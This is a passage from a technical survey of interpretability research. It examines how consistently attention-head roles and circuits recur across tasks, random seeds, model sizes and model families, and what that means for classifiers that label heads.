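The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is evidence of a shared method only if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues checked two such tasks in GPT-2 medium, naming capital cities and choosing a plausible end year for an event. Only 17% to 25% of the components in those circuits also appear in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits.

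That comparison isn't quite fair, because the two new circuits include many MLP blocks, while the 78% figure is for heads only. Four of the capitals circuit's seven heads are also used in IOI and Colored Objects, so even unrelated tasks can share many of their heads.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this more systematically on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to approximate activation patching.

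They then compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with how much it lost when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. The last column below shows how much more it lost when they removed its own.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
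| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from one example to the next but barely specific to their task. Neuron circuits are more task-specific but less consistent. Circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. The two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

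Li and Subramani conclude that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm, a criticism aimed partly at the work on Colored Objects. They are right that overlap alone can't show a shared algorithm. But their results are weaker evidence about attention heads than the table suggests, because many of the EAP-IG circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits are heads.

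One of the three heads is an attention sink, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. These heads show that a head can have a stable role and also be needed for every task. The attention sink's label is correct on all six tasks, but it doesn't help explain how the model solves any of them. A mover head that copies names in one task and colours in another also keeps its label, because its role is general.

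Showing that a role is shared therefore means checking what each head attends to and writes on both tasks, as Merullo and colleagues did for the movers. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives another reason not to rely on overlap. Among string-editing circuits, those for reversing, swapping and shifting overlap more than most (0.36 to 0.42, against 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs), but they perform worse than the others on tasks they were not built from.

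### Labelled heads on ordinary text

The circuits above all come from prompts written for a particular task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad sample of text. The HeadVis tool shows where a head attends and which features of the text account for it.

Some of these heads perform a looser, "fuzzy" kind of induction. In a poem, one head matched the "ee" sound at the ends of lines. It attended from "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream", and then promoted a line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies the token it attends to. Other heads match words with their translations, their opposites, or items at the same position in another list.

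The induction score misses these heads because it counts only exact repeats. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a similar split between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole concepts. Scores for the two kinds of copying were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. A low induction score therefore rules out only the literal form of induction.

A second head was already known from work on how the model wraps lines of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two unrelated things:

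- In years, which the tokenizer splits in two, it attends from the second part to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct. In both of these examples the head attends to the previous token, so on text full of long words it might be mistaken for a previous-token head. Even an accurate description can miss the limits of a behaviour. The head responds strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones, and neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed this cutoff.

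A third head had been labelled an "answer selection" head because, on multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct answer and copies its letter. None of the ordinary texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, it attends to and copies content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as the right sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Its activations don't form clusters, and the tentative conclusion is that it has one general behaviour. If so, the original label is accurate but far too narrow.

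The fourth case shows that controlled tests can mislead. One head was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. A classifier benchmarked on that test would look almost perfect. On ordinary text, however, some of the head's examples have nothing to do with places, and many are hard to fit to the rule.

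The words alone also don't explain some of the head's attention. In a text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. A classifier whose only input is attention maps has no data on what the earlier head wrote.

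### Why one label per head isn't enough

A classifier that returns a single label has to choose among the line-width head's three behaviours, and its choice will depend on the test text. Text with many line breaks would favour one label, and text with many long words another. Both labels would be correct, but a check against a single reference label would count one as an error. Single labels also cause problems in training. If the reference label is "line width", the classifier learns to treat attention between the pieces of a word as a sign of a line-width head.

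Attention heads are well suited to doing several jobs because a head can write in many directions of the residual stream, which lets later layers distinguish its outputs. A single MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it does several jobs, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

A better design scores each role separately, allows a head to have several roles or none, and records which texts the scores came from. Xu's method already allows several labels per head because it screens for one role at a time. Allowing several labels would be enough for the line-width head but not for the answer selection head, which needs a broader label rather than more labels.

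It isn't clear how common such heads are, because Luger and colleagues chose a handful to study rather than sampling at random. But they found the line-width head's extra behaviours without much searching, and expect to find more heads like it.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Labels can change from one sample of text to the next, even when the task is fixed and the definition is simple. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model must predict the target. The study used words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set, and took three fresh samples for each. Repeating this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

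The circuits often had different connections but worked equally well. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. A circuit from one sample still had 99% to 102% of its usual accuracy on another sample from the same band. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Transferring activations between prompts from different bands also worked in the four larger models.

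All these exchanges were within one model, so they don't show that circuits from different models are interchangeable. As a control, the study used small transformers that had learned two separate mechanisms, copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. Circuits for one mechanism did not work for the other, so the test can detect a real difference.

This is probably because a model has several routes to the same result. The search algorithm removes connections one at a time, and small differences between samples can determine which of two equally good routes it keeps.

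The study also labelled each head by applying thresholds to its attention. Between 77% and 87% of the labels stayed the same from one sample to another. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

Some of the agreement in these figures would be expected by chance, because most heads fall into two broad classes, attention sinks and heads with no dominant pattern. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 31% to 52% of heads, depending on the model.

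The comparison of two definitions of induction is even more misleading. The study's default definition uses the position one earlier than the usual definition does, yet the resulting labels agree on 86.9% of all heads. The published percentages imply that the default definition labels only 27 of the 1,088 heads as induction heads, while the usual one labels 100, so the default misses at least 73 of those 100. When a role is rare, two definitions can agree on most heads overall even though they assign the role to mostly different heads.

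The standard labels in GPT-2 small have a similar weakness. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the model's heads by their scores for several roles and compared the top ten for each role with the labels from the original IOI study. Every previous-token head was in the top ten for its role, but only two of the four induction heads were. The other two, 5.8 and 5.9, may still do induction on IOI prompts. But a classifier trained on the IOI labels would learn a different boundary for "induction head" than one trained on the top-ten list.

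### How unstable circuits produce noisy labels

Suppose a researcher builds a training set from a circuit, labeling each head in the circuit with its role and every other head "none". If a second run of the circuit search omits a head, that head's label changes from a role to "none" even though its weights and attention patterns are the same, so no classifier can predict both labels from them.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits from the same frequency band have an average overlap of 0.385. If they are the same size, each contains

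2 × 0.385 / (1 + 0.385) ≈ 56%

of the other's connections. A classifier that reproduced the first circuit perfectly would therefore have a precision and recall of only 56% when tested against the second. Membership should be more stable for heads than for connections, because a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. Still, some of a classifier's apparent errors may really be errors in the labels.

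The noise is also systematic, because the search is most likely to drop components that have substitutes, such as backup heads. A classifier trained on the result learns to label some heads "none" even though they can perform the role.

A classifier may also learn which components the search method tends to select. Li and Subramani found that two methods often choose different components for the same task. If the same method labels both the training model and the test model, a classifier could seem to transfer well because it has learned that method's tendencies.

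Repeating the search reduces the problem. In the four larger Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that connections present in at least three of the five word sets recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Researchers could train only on heads that appear in most runs, or give a head found in one of three runs a weight of one third instead of a firm label.

Previous-token heads and induction heads that fit the usual definition are good candidates for such training sets. In every model, previous-token heads were overrepresented in the part of the circuit shared by all five word sets. In the largest model, that shared part included all 25 heads with the usual induction pattern.

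## Do roles recur across random seeds and model sizes?

Unlike a new prompt or task, a new random seed changes every weight in a model, and it is the smallest change that does so. The seed is the number that determines the model's starting weights. Researchers can train the same design on the same data with several seeds and check whether the same roles appear each time. A new model size is a larger change because it also alters the number of layers and heads.

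### Matching heads between retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 models from 26 GPT-style designs with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, some without MLP blocks. They trained 24 of the designs 50 times each and the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small, five times each.

A head's number doesn't identify a corresponding head in another model, so researchers compared attention maps. Given the same text, models with the same tokenizer produce maps whose rows and columns stand for the same tokens.

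1. Run the same 100 prompts through two retrained models.
2. For each pair of heads in the same layer, compute the cosine similarity of their attention maps and average it over the prompts.
3. For each head in the first model, keep the similarity of its best match in the second.
4. Repeat with every other retrained model and average the results. This average is the head's stability.

Suppose a head's best match has a similarity of 0.9 in one retrained model and 0.7 in another. Its stability over those two models is 0.8.

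In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. This dip was larger in models with more layers. In designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

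The choice of optimizer also affected stability. The eight-layer example used Adam, a standard optimizer. AdamW adds a form of weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Using AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the attention-only models, and barely changed how well they predicted text. The gain was small in shallower models with MLP blocks.

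A possible reason is that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, a pattern found in all 18 designs with at least four layers. The median correlation, calculated from the published values, is −0.69, though each correlation uses only 4 to 12 layers. Most large language models are trained with some form of weight decay, so the results for plain Adam may understate their stability.

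### What a stability of 0.70 means for a role

The stability measure doesn't assign roles to heads, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads keep their role. A head could do the same job in two models with different attention patterns.

High stability can also be misleading. Suppose that, at some position, two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 10% to one other token, different for each head. Their cosine similarity at that position is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. An induction head and a previous-token head that are both strong attention sinks would therefore look almost identical, even though the remaining attention distinguishes their roles.

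A good match is also easier to find in a layer where all the heads are similar, because nearly any of them will match well. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than heads in the middle layers do. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect how distinctive those heads are rather than how poorly they recur.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the similarity measure also contributes to the drop. The first token can attend only to itself, so every pair of attention maps agrees there. The lowest possible similarity for *n* tokens is therefore 1/*n*, or 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

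Two heads can have identical attention patterns but write different outputs. This measure would count a name mover and a negative name mover as a good match, even though they have opposite effects.

The unstable heads may still be important. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the less stable ones tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream looked more stable than the heads, but the two aren't directly comparable because the residual stream's score ignores rotations. Its apparent stability fits McCann's finding that copies of Pythia-70m differ largely by a rotation.

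### Six models that learned the same task

Xu studied a specific job in six copies of a model, each trained from a different random seed. Each copy has 51 million parameters and 128 heads in eight layers. Xu trained them on simple children's stories, some of which included a secret code that the model had to repeat later in the text. All six copies learned to do this.

To find the responsible heads, Xu tracked the participation ratio of each head's output during training and picked the heads whose ratio changed most. A large rise means that a head has gone from outputting nearly the same vector every time to outputting different vectors for different codes.

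| Seed | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| s42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| s271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| s149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| s256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| s123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| s314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

We should expect head numbers to differ, since the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary. For the same reason, 7.13 probably appears in three seeds by coincidence. The difference in layers is more surprising. The s42 model uses layer 0, the first layer, while the selected heads in the other five models are all in the last three layers. A classifier that had learned from s42 to look for this role in layer 0 would fail on the other five.

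Xu then selected heads in one model and removed them from another. The table shows accuracy on the secret-code test after 4,000 training steps for s42 and 2,000 for s271.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of s42 | Accuracy of s271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four selected in s42 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four selected in s271 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

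In s42, removing the heads selected in s271 did almost nothing, as one would expect if the two models use different heads. But in s271, removing the heads selected in s42 did as much damage as removing the heads selected in s271 itself. The second result contradicts a figure caption in the same work, according to which no such swap had an effect.

Xu concludes that both models use the same four heads in layer 0 and that s271 also uses later heads. But if s271 relied on four particular heads among the 16 in layer 0, the chance that they would have the same numbers as in s42 would be 1 in 1,820. Perhaps removing any four heads from layer 0 would harm s271's performance. The random control can't rule this out because it removed heads only from layers 6 and 7.

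If Xu's reading is right, the search procedure missed half of the circuit in s271. Even if it isn't, the procedure's signal was weaker there than in s42. The selected heads' participation ratios changed by only 9 to 11 in s271, compared with 20 to 23 in s42, where no other head's ratio changed by more than 12. The evidence that the procedure finds the right heads is therefore strong for s42 but less convincing for s271.

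The procedure also doesn't show what the heads do. Xu checked this separately for s42 and found that the four heads gave 14% to 27% of their attention to the secret code, while no other head in the layer gave more than 7%. The differences between seeds may affect behaviour too. On harder examples, which had a longer gap between the code and the question, s271 reached 66% accuracy and s42 reached 33%.

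### Previous-token heads appear on schedule

Trott studied a much simpler role, attending to the previous token, in 36 models (nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters). At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model ordinary stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, regardless of the seed. A single function of the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score across all 36 models. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

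The heads' positions were less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was sometimes in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth. Positions varied more between model sizes. Unlike the results on timing, the results on position also changed when Trott scored heads by dividing their attention to the previous token by their attention to the current token.

Model size also had a modest effect. In larger models, previous-token attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply, and reached a higher peak. A fixed threshold could therefore detect the role in a large model but miss a weaker version in a small one. Trott didn't test what the heads contribute to predictions, so these results describe the heads' attention pattern but don't confirm their function.

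Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, also found that a less familiar role emerged at a similar time across seeds but in different positions. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. The strongest head was in the third layer in about half the seeds and in the fourth in the rest.

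For a role classifier, the variation in where heads form matters more than the consistency in when they form. Most developers release only the finished model, so a classifier usually can't use the time a head formed. It can always use the layer number, but the exact number is a poor clue to a head's role, even across small models that differ only in random seed.

### Few neurons have a counterpart

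Single neurons recur much less than these simple attention patterns. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs.

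The few neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret and fell into a small number of families. A classifier that labels neurons by matching activations would therefore have some clear targets in a new model but would leave nearly all the neurons unlabelled.

Two models can divide the same computation differently among their neurons, so the low share doesn't prove that the models compute different things. The rotations McCann found between copies of Pythia-70m are an example of this in the residual stream.

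### The IOI circuit at several sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides the best early evidence on size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, on four simple tasks, including IOI.

They scored heads with tests that earlier researchers had developed on other models, such as one for copying names. For their detailed analysis of IOI, they kept a head only if it scored above 10% on the relevant test and if removing it hurt the model's performance. They then measured how much of each step in the circuit these heads explained. For the last step, where heads write the answer, they divided the effect of removing the labelled heads by the effect of removing every head that could act at that point.

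In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the labelled heads accounted for more than 70% of the last step and generally more than half of each of the other steps. All of these models had name movers and S-inhibition heads. The 160-million-parameter circuit had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones did. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

This is good evidence that the main IOI roles recur across sizes. It is also some evidence of classifier transfer, because the scores came from other models and ablation confirmed the heads selected with them. But because heads had to pass both tests, the analysis leaves out the scores' errors. A head that passed the name-copying test but failed the ablation test would be dropped instead of counted as a false positive.

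One role, copy suppression, had a different effect on the task in Pythia than in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict. This makes the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that it helps in Pythia, because the heads there mostly suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

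Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But the number of heads in a given role doesn't always grow with model size. At Xu's 50× threshold, 11 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads are induction heads (2.9%), compared with only 3 of Pythia-1B's 128 (2.3%). For a role classifier, the number of heads in a model may matter more than the number of parameters, which is the usual measure of size.

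### Heads that change jobs during training

The roles in the IOI circuit persisted during training even as the heads performing them changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", lost that ability late in training while another head gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same, and Tigges and colleagues found no sudden change in the overall method it used.

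A label can therefore become inaccurate if a developer continues to train the model, though this doesn't always happen. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after. But the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens of similar text, compared with 300 billion tokens in Pythia's training.

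Tigges and colleagues also report that circuits in larger models keep more of the same components over time. Some of the turnover in small models could be noise from the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that repeated searches of one finished model can return different circuits. Comparisons between checkpoints, seeds or sizes therefore need repeated searches of the same model as a baseline, to separate search noise from differences between models.

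### Roles that broaden with size

A role can also cover more cases in larger models. Rivière and Trott tested this by changing their sentences about ambiguous words. In Pythia-14M, two heads in the third layer seemed to link "lamb" to "friendly". When "friendly lamb" became "friendly sort of lamb", one of them attended mainly to "of". It was behaving like a previous-token head, which the original sentences couldn't show because the disambiguating word always came immediately before the noun.

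The other head still found "friendly", but it didn't respond reliably when a verb determined the meaning, as in "He swung the bat". Several heads in Pythia-410M handled both changes. So although heads in both models pass the original test, a label like "disambiguation head" is misleading for the small model and closer to correct for the larger one.

These heads were also harder to confirm by ablation in the larger model. Switching off the attention of the selected heads had about 30 times as much effect on disambiguation in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and some of them probably do overlapping work. An ablation threshold set on the small model would reject heads in the larger model that fit the label better than the small model's heads do.

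### A role that small models lacked

Some roles can't recur in a smaller model because the model lacks the skill they serve. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's family of language models, answers multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing among four letters.

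The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to connect an answer to its letter. Only the largest model beat chance on an artificial test of that ability alone.

Lieberum and colleagues ranked the 5,120 attention heads and the MLP blocks of Chinchilla 70B by their direct effect on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The 32 heads included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. These heads seemed to identify that letter by its place in the list, such as "the third item". But this explanation worked only in part when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

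The methods worked at 70 billion parameters, but the labels had to come from a new analysis. A classifier trained on Chinchilla 7B would have had no "correct letter" heads to learn from. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. Size may therefore not be the cause, and a smaller model trained on more of these questions might develop such heads.

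More recent work on large models mostly tests particular detectors rather than comparing whole circuits. Pinier and colleagues used attention templates and found similar profiles in models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Elhelo and Geva used weight-based scores to identify important name-copying heads in Llama-3.1 70B. Both studies show that a signature can recur at around 70 billion parameters, but neither traces how the heads work together, which Tigges and colleagues did for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

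### Which kinds of role persist

Previous-token and induction heads have the strongest record of recurring. Trott suggests that this is because their roles involve the tokens themselves, not concepts that people have chosen, and because they help the model predict the next token in almost any text. Xu found one extremely selective previous-token head in each of three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In most of the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

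Name movers and S-inhibition heads recur across the Pythia sizes that can do the IOI task, but the evidence covers only one training run per size and one simple task. Supporting roles recur less reliably. For example, Pythia-160M lacks duplicate-token heads. Roles that serve a narrow skill, such as retrieving a secret code or choosing a letter, depend on whether the model learned that skill, and they can appear at very different depths.

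It is unclear whether transfer will be easier or harder in larger models. The retraining experiments all used models with at most 410 million parameters. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads recur less well in deeper models, while Trott found that the training curves of previous-token attention become more alike as models grow. Both findings can be true if simple roles converge as models grow while the more specialised heads in the middle layers diverge.

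## Do roles recur across model families and architectures?

Several roles recur across model families, but researchers often found them by analysing each model from scratch, which doesn't test whether a classifier transfers. Finding a role in two models from different families is stronger evidence of universality than finding it in two seeds of one design, because the families differ in several ways at once. Those multiple differences also make it hard to say why a role is missing from one of the models.

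### Scores that moved between families unchanged

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn one item of an ordered list into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Their score uses only weights:

1. As in MAPS, use the weights to calculate the logits the head would write if it attended only to a given token.
2. Compare the logits within one list. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day.
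3. Repeat this for eight lists, which include the numbers up to 200, the months and the letters of the alphabet.
4. Label the head a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens.

The same score and cutoff identified successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, so this rule is a good candidate for classifier transfer. A random head would pass on about one in 200 numbers and one in seven days of the week, so passing on half the tokens can't be luck. But plain numbers make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could get the label by incrementing numbers alone. The score also ignores attention, so it doesn't show when a model uses the head.

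Analysis of one head in Pythia-1.4B suggests why a single head can handle so many lists. The vectors for "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a component that represents the last digit of each token's place in its list. Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to read this digit from numbers, and it was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists.

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) reused a behavioural score in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. The model reads a long text with one relevant sentence hidden in it and answers a question by repeating part of that sentence. A head gets a point each time the token it attends to most strongly is in the hidden sentence and matches the token the model is writing. Its score is its points divided by the sentence's length, and an average score of 0.01 makes it a "retrieval head".

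In Qwen2.5-7B, 26% of the heads passed the same threshold in at least one of five languages, compared with 21% in Phi-3.5 and 18% in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 42% to 58% of these heads passed it in all five, so many heads' labels depend on the language of the test.

The score finds important heads in more than one family. Masking the 25 highest-scoring heads lowered average accuracy on a multilingual exam from 36.6% to 28.8% in Qwen and from 29.3% to 12.1% in Llama. Masking random heads lowered it only to 36.1% in Qwen and 25.5% in Llama. Because only the top 25 heads were masked, this supports the ranking more than the threshold, which labels about 200 heads per model.

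The score also misses heads that retrieve a word in one language while the model writes its translation, so Patel and colleagues built a second score for them. In Qwen, the top 15 heads on each score shared at most six heads in any language, and masking the top 25 heads on the second score reduced average exam accuracy further, to 17.9%.

### Circuits traced again in each model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a model of the same design and size trained only on Chinese. They translated the IOI sentences and traced the circuit separately in each model. Both models detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. Both have three name movers, but CPM's are in different positions (8.9, 9.10 and 11.7) from GPT-2's.

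The circuits differ in how they lower logits. GPT-2 has negative name movers, which Zhang and colleagues didn't find in CPM. CPM instead has a copy suppression head, which gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads. CPM is also worse at the task, scoring the right name higher 84.5% of the time, against 99.5% for GPT-2. The two models differ in language and training data but share an architecture.

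They also studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model from another family. They used path patching to find the important heads, then checked the heads' roles with the tests from the original IOI study, and the results matched. BLOOM uses mostly the same heads for English and Chinese. How often each head was active had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese tasks, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task.

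Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, covered three families with Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. In Qwen, the circuit works as follows:

1. "Writer" heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the vector of the label that follows it.
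2. "Reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
3. "Brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' preference for it.

Gao and Gao selected heads separately in each model, then tested them on new prompts. They measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Removing 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats in Qwen and 0.56 in Llama. Removing 24 brake heads raised it by 1.39 in Qwen and 1.90 in Llama. Removing random sets of the same size changed it by at most 0.22. In SmolLM3, on another set of prompts, removing 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 1.32.

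Some of this agreement was inevitable. For example, a class stored in a label's vector can guide attention to that label only through the label's key. Gao and Gao list such links separately from those that could have turned out differently in training. The brakes belong to the second group, so finding them in all three families is more informative.

The models also differ in how many heads compute the new sentence's class, which would affect a detector. In Qwen, two heads do much of this computation, while in SmolLM3 and Llama it is spread over many. Removing any single head in Llama's upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, so a detector that tests heads one at a time could miss both the readers and the brakes.

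Induction scores were also misleading, because a high score doesn't show whether a head helps or hinders this kind of in-context learning. The 16 Llama heads that scored highest on a generic induction test kept the readers' attention on the first token, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat.

### The same stages in 18 models

Similarities between model families are clearest when researchers look at whole layers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Their ORION collection contains 15 sets of tasks in which the model has to find something in a given text.

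Suppose one prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a request for his name, and a second prompt contains a different story and a request for the city. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time. Copying an early layer changed nothing, and copying a late layer produced the second prompt's answer. But copying a middle layer made the model answer "Paris", which answers the second prompt's request using the first prompt's story. The middle layers must therefore have processed the request before later layers looked up the answer.

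This happened in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs in which the model could do the task reliably. The exceptions include an abstract induction task in large models. The procedure was the same everywhere, though it searched for the best layer in each model. It locates a stage of processing and doesn't label heads.

The heads that carry out these stages are much less consistent. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found that the components writing the answer changed with superficial details of the prompt. Some heads retrieved the city only if it had a particular name, such as Cusco. A label like "city-retrieval head" could therefore be wrong for a different city in the same model, even though the two stages recur in all four families.

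### One set of screens on three models

Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tests more directly whether fixed detectors give useful labels in different families, applying the same screens to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE on four tasks. For IOI, Xu used the previous-token and induction screens from the earlier three-step recipe and added two more. A name-mover candidate attends from the last token to the indirect object more than to the subject. An S-inhibition candidate attends at least twice as much to the subject as to the indirect object, with at least 10% of its attention on the subject.

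The table shows accuracy on IOI, then how many percentage points it changed when Xu replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different screen has the largest harmful effect in each model. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the procedure on a new model but have to find the circuit again.

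The random controls weaken some of these results. Xu first compared each screen with a single draw of random heads from the same layers. In OLMo, that draw raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the S-inhibition effect as infinitely larger than the random one. Ten draws lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, reducing the ratio to 4.8. Xu's final summary still lists the ratio as infinite.

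Such ratios are hard to compare because the denominator may be close to zero. OLMoE's name movers have a ratio of 34, against 7.4 for Pythia's S-inhibition heads. But OLMoE's effect is 3.4 standard deviations from the random average and Pythia's is 3.9, so Pythia's result is slightly stronger by that measure. The effect of OLMo's name movers is within one standard deviation of the random average.

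The ten-draw results don't include the 82-point drop in Pythia, the largest effect. Still, removing the same previous-token heads did not reduce Pythia's performance on another of the four tasks, so the drop doesn't simply reflect general damage to the model.

### Pythia's apparently useless name movers

In Pythia, removing the five heads that looked most like name movers did not reduce accuracy. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that these heads only attend to the matching name. Other explanations are possible. For example, the screen uses only attention, so it can't distinguish name movers from negative name movers, and removing a mixture of the two could leave accuracy much the same.

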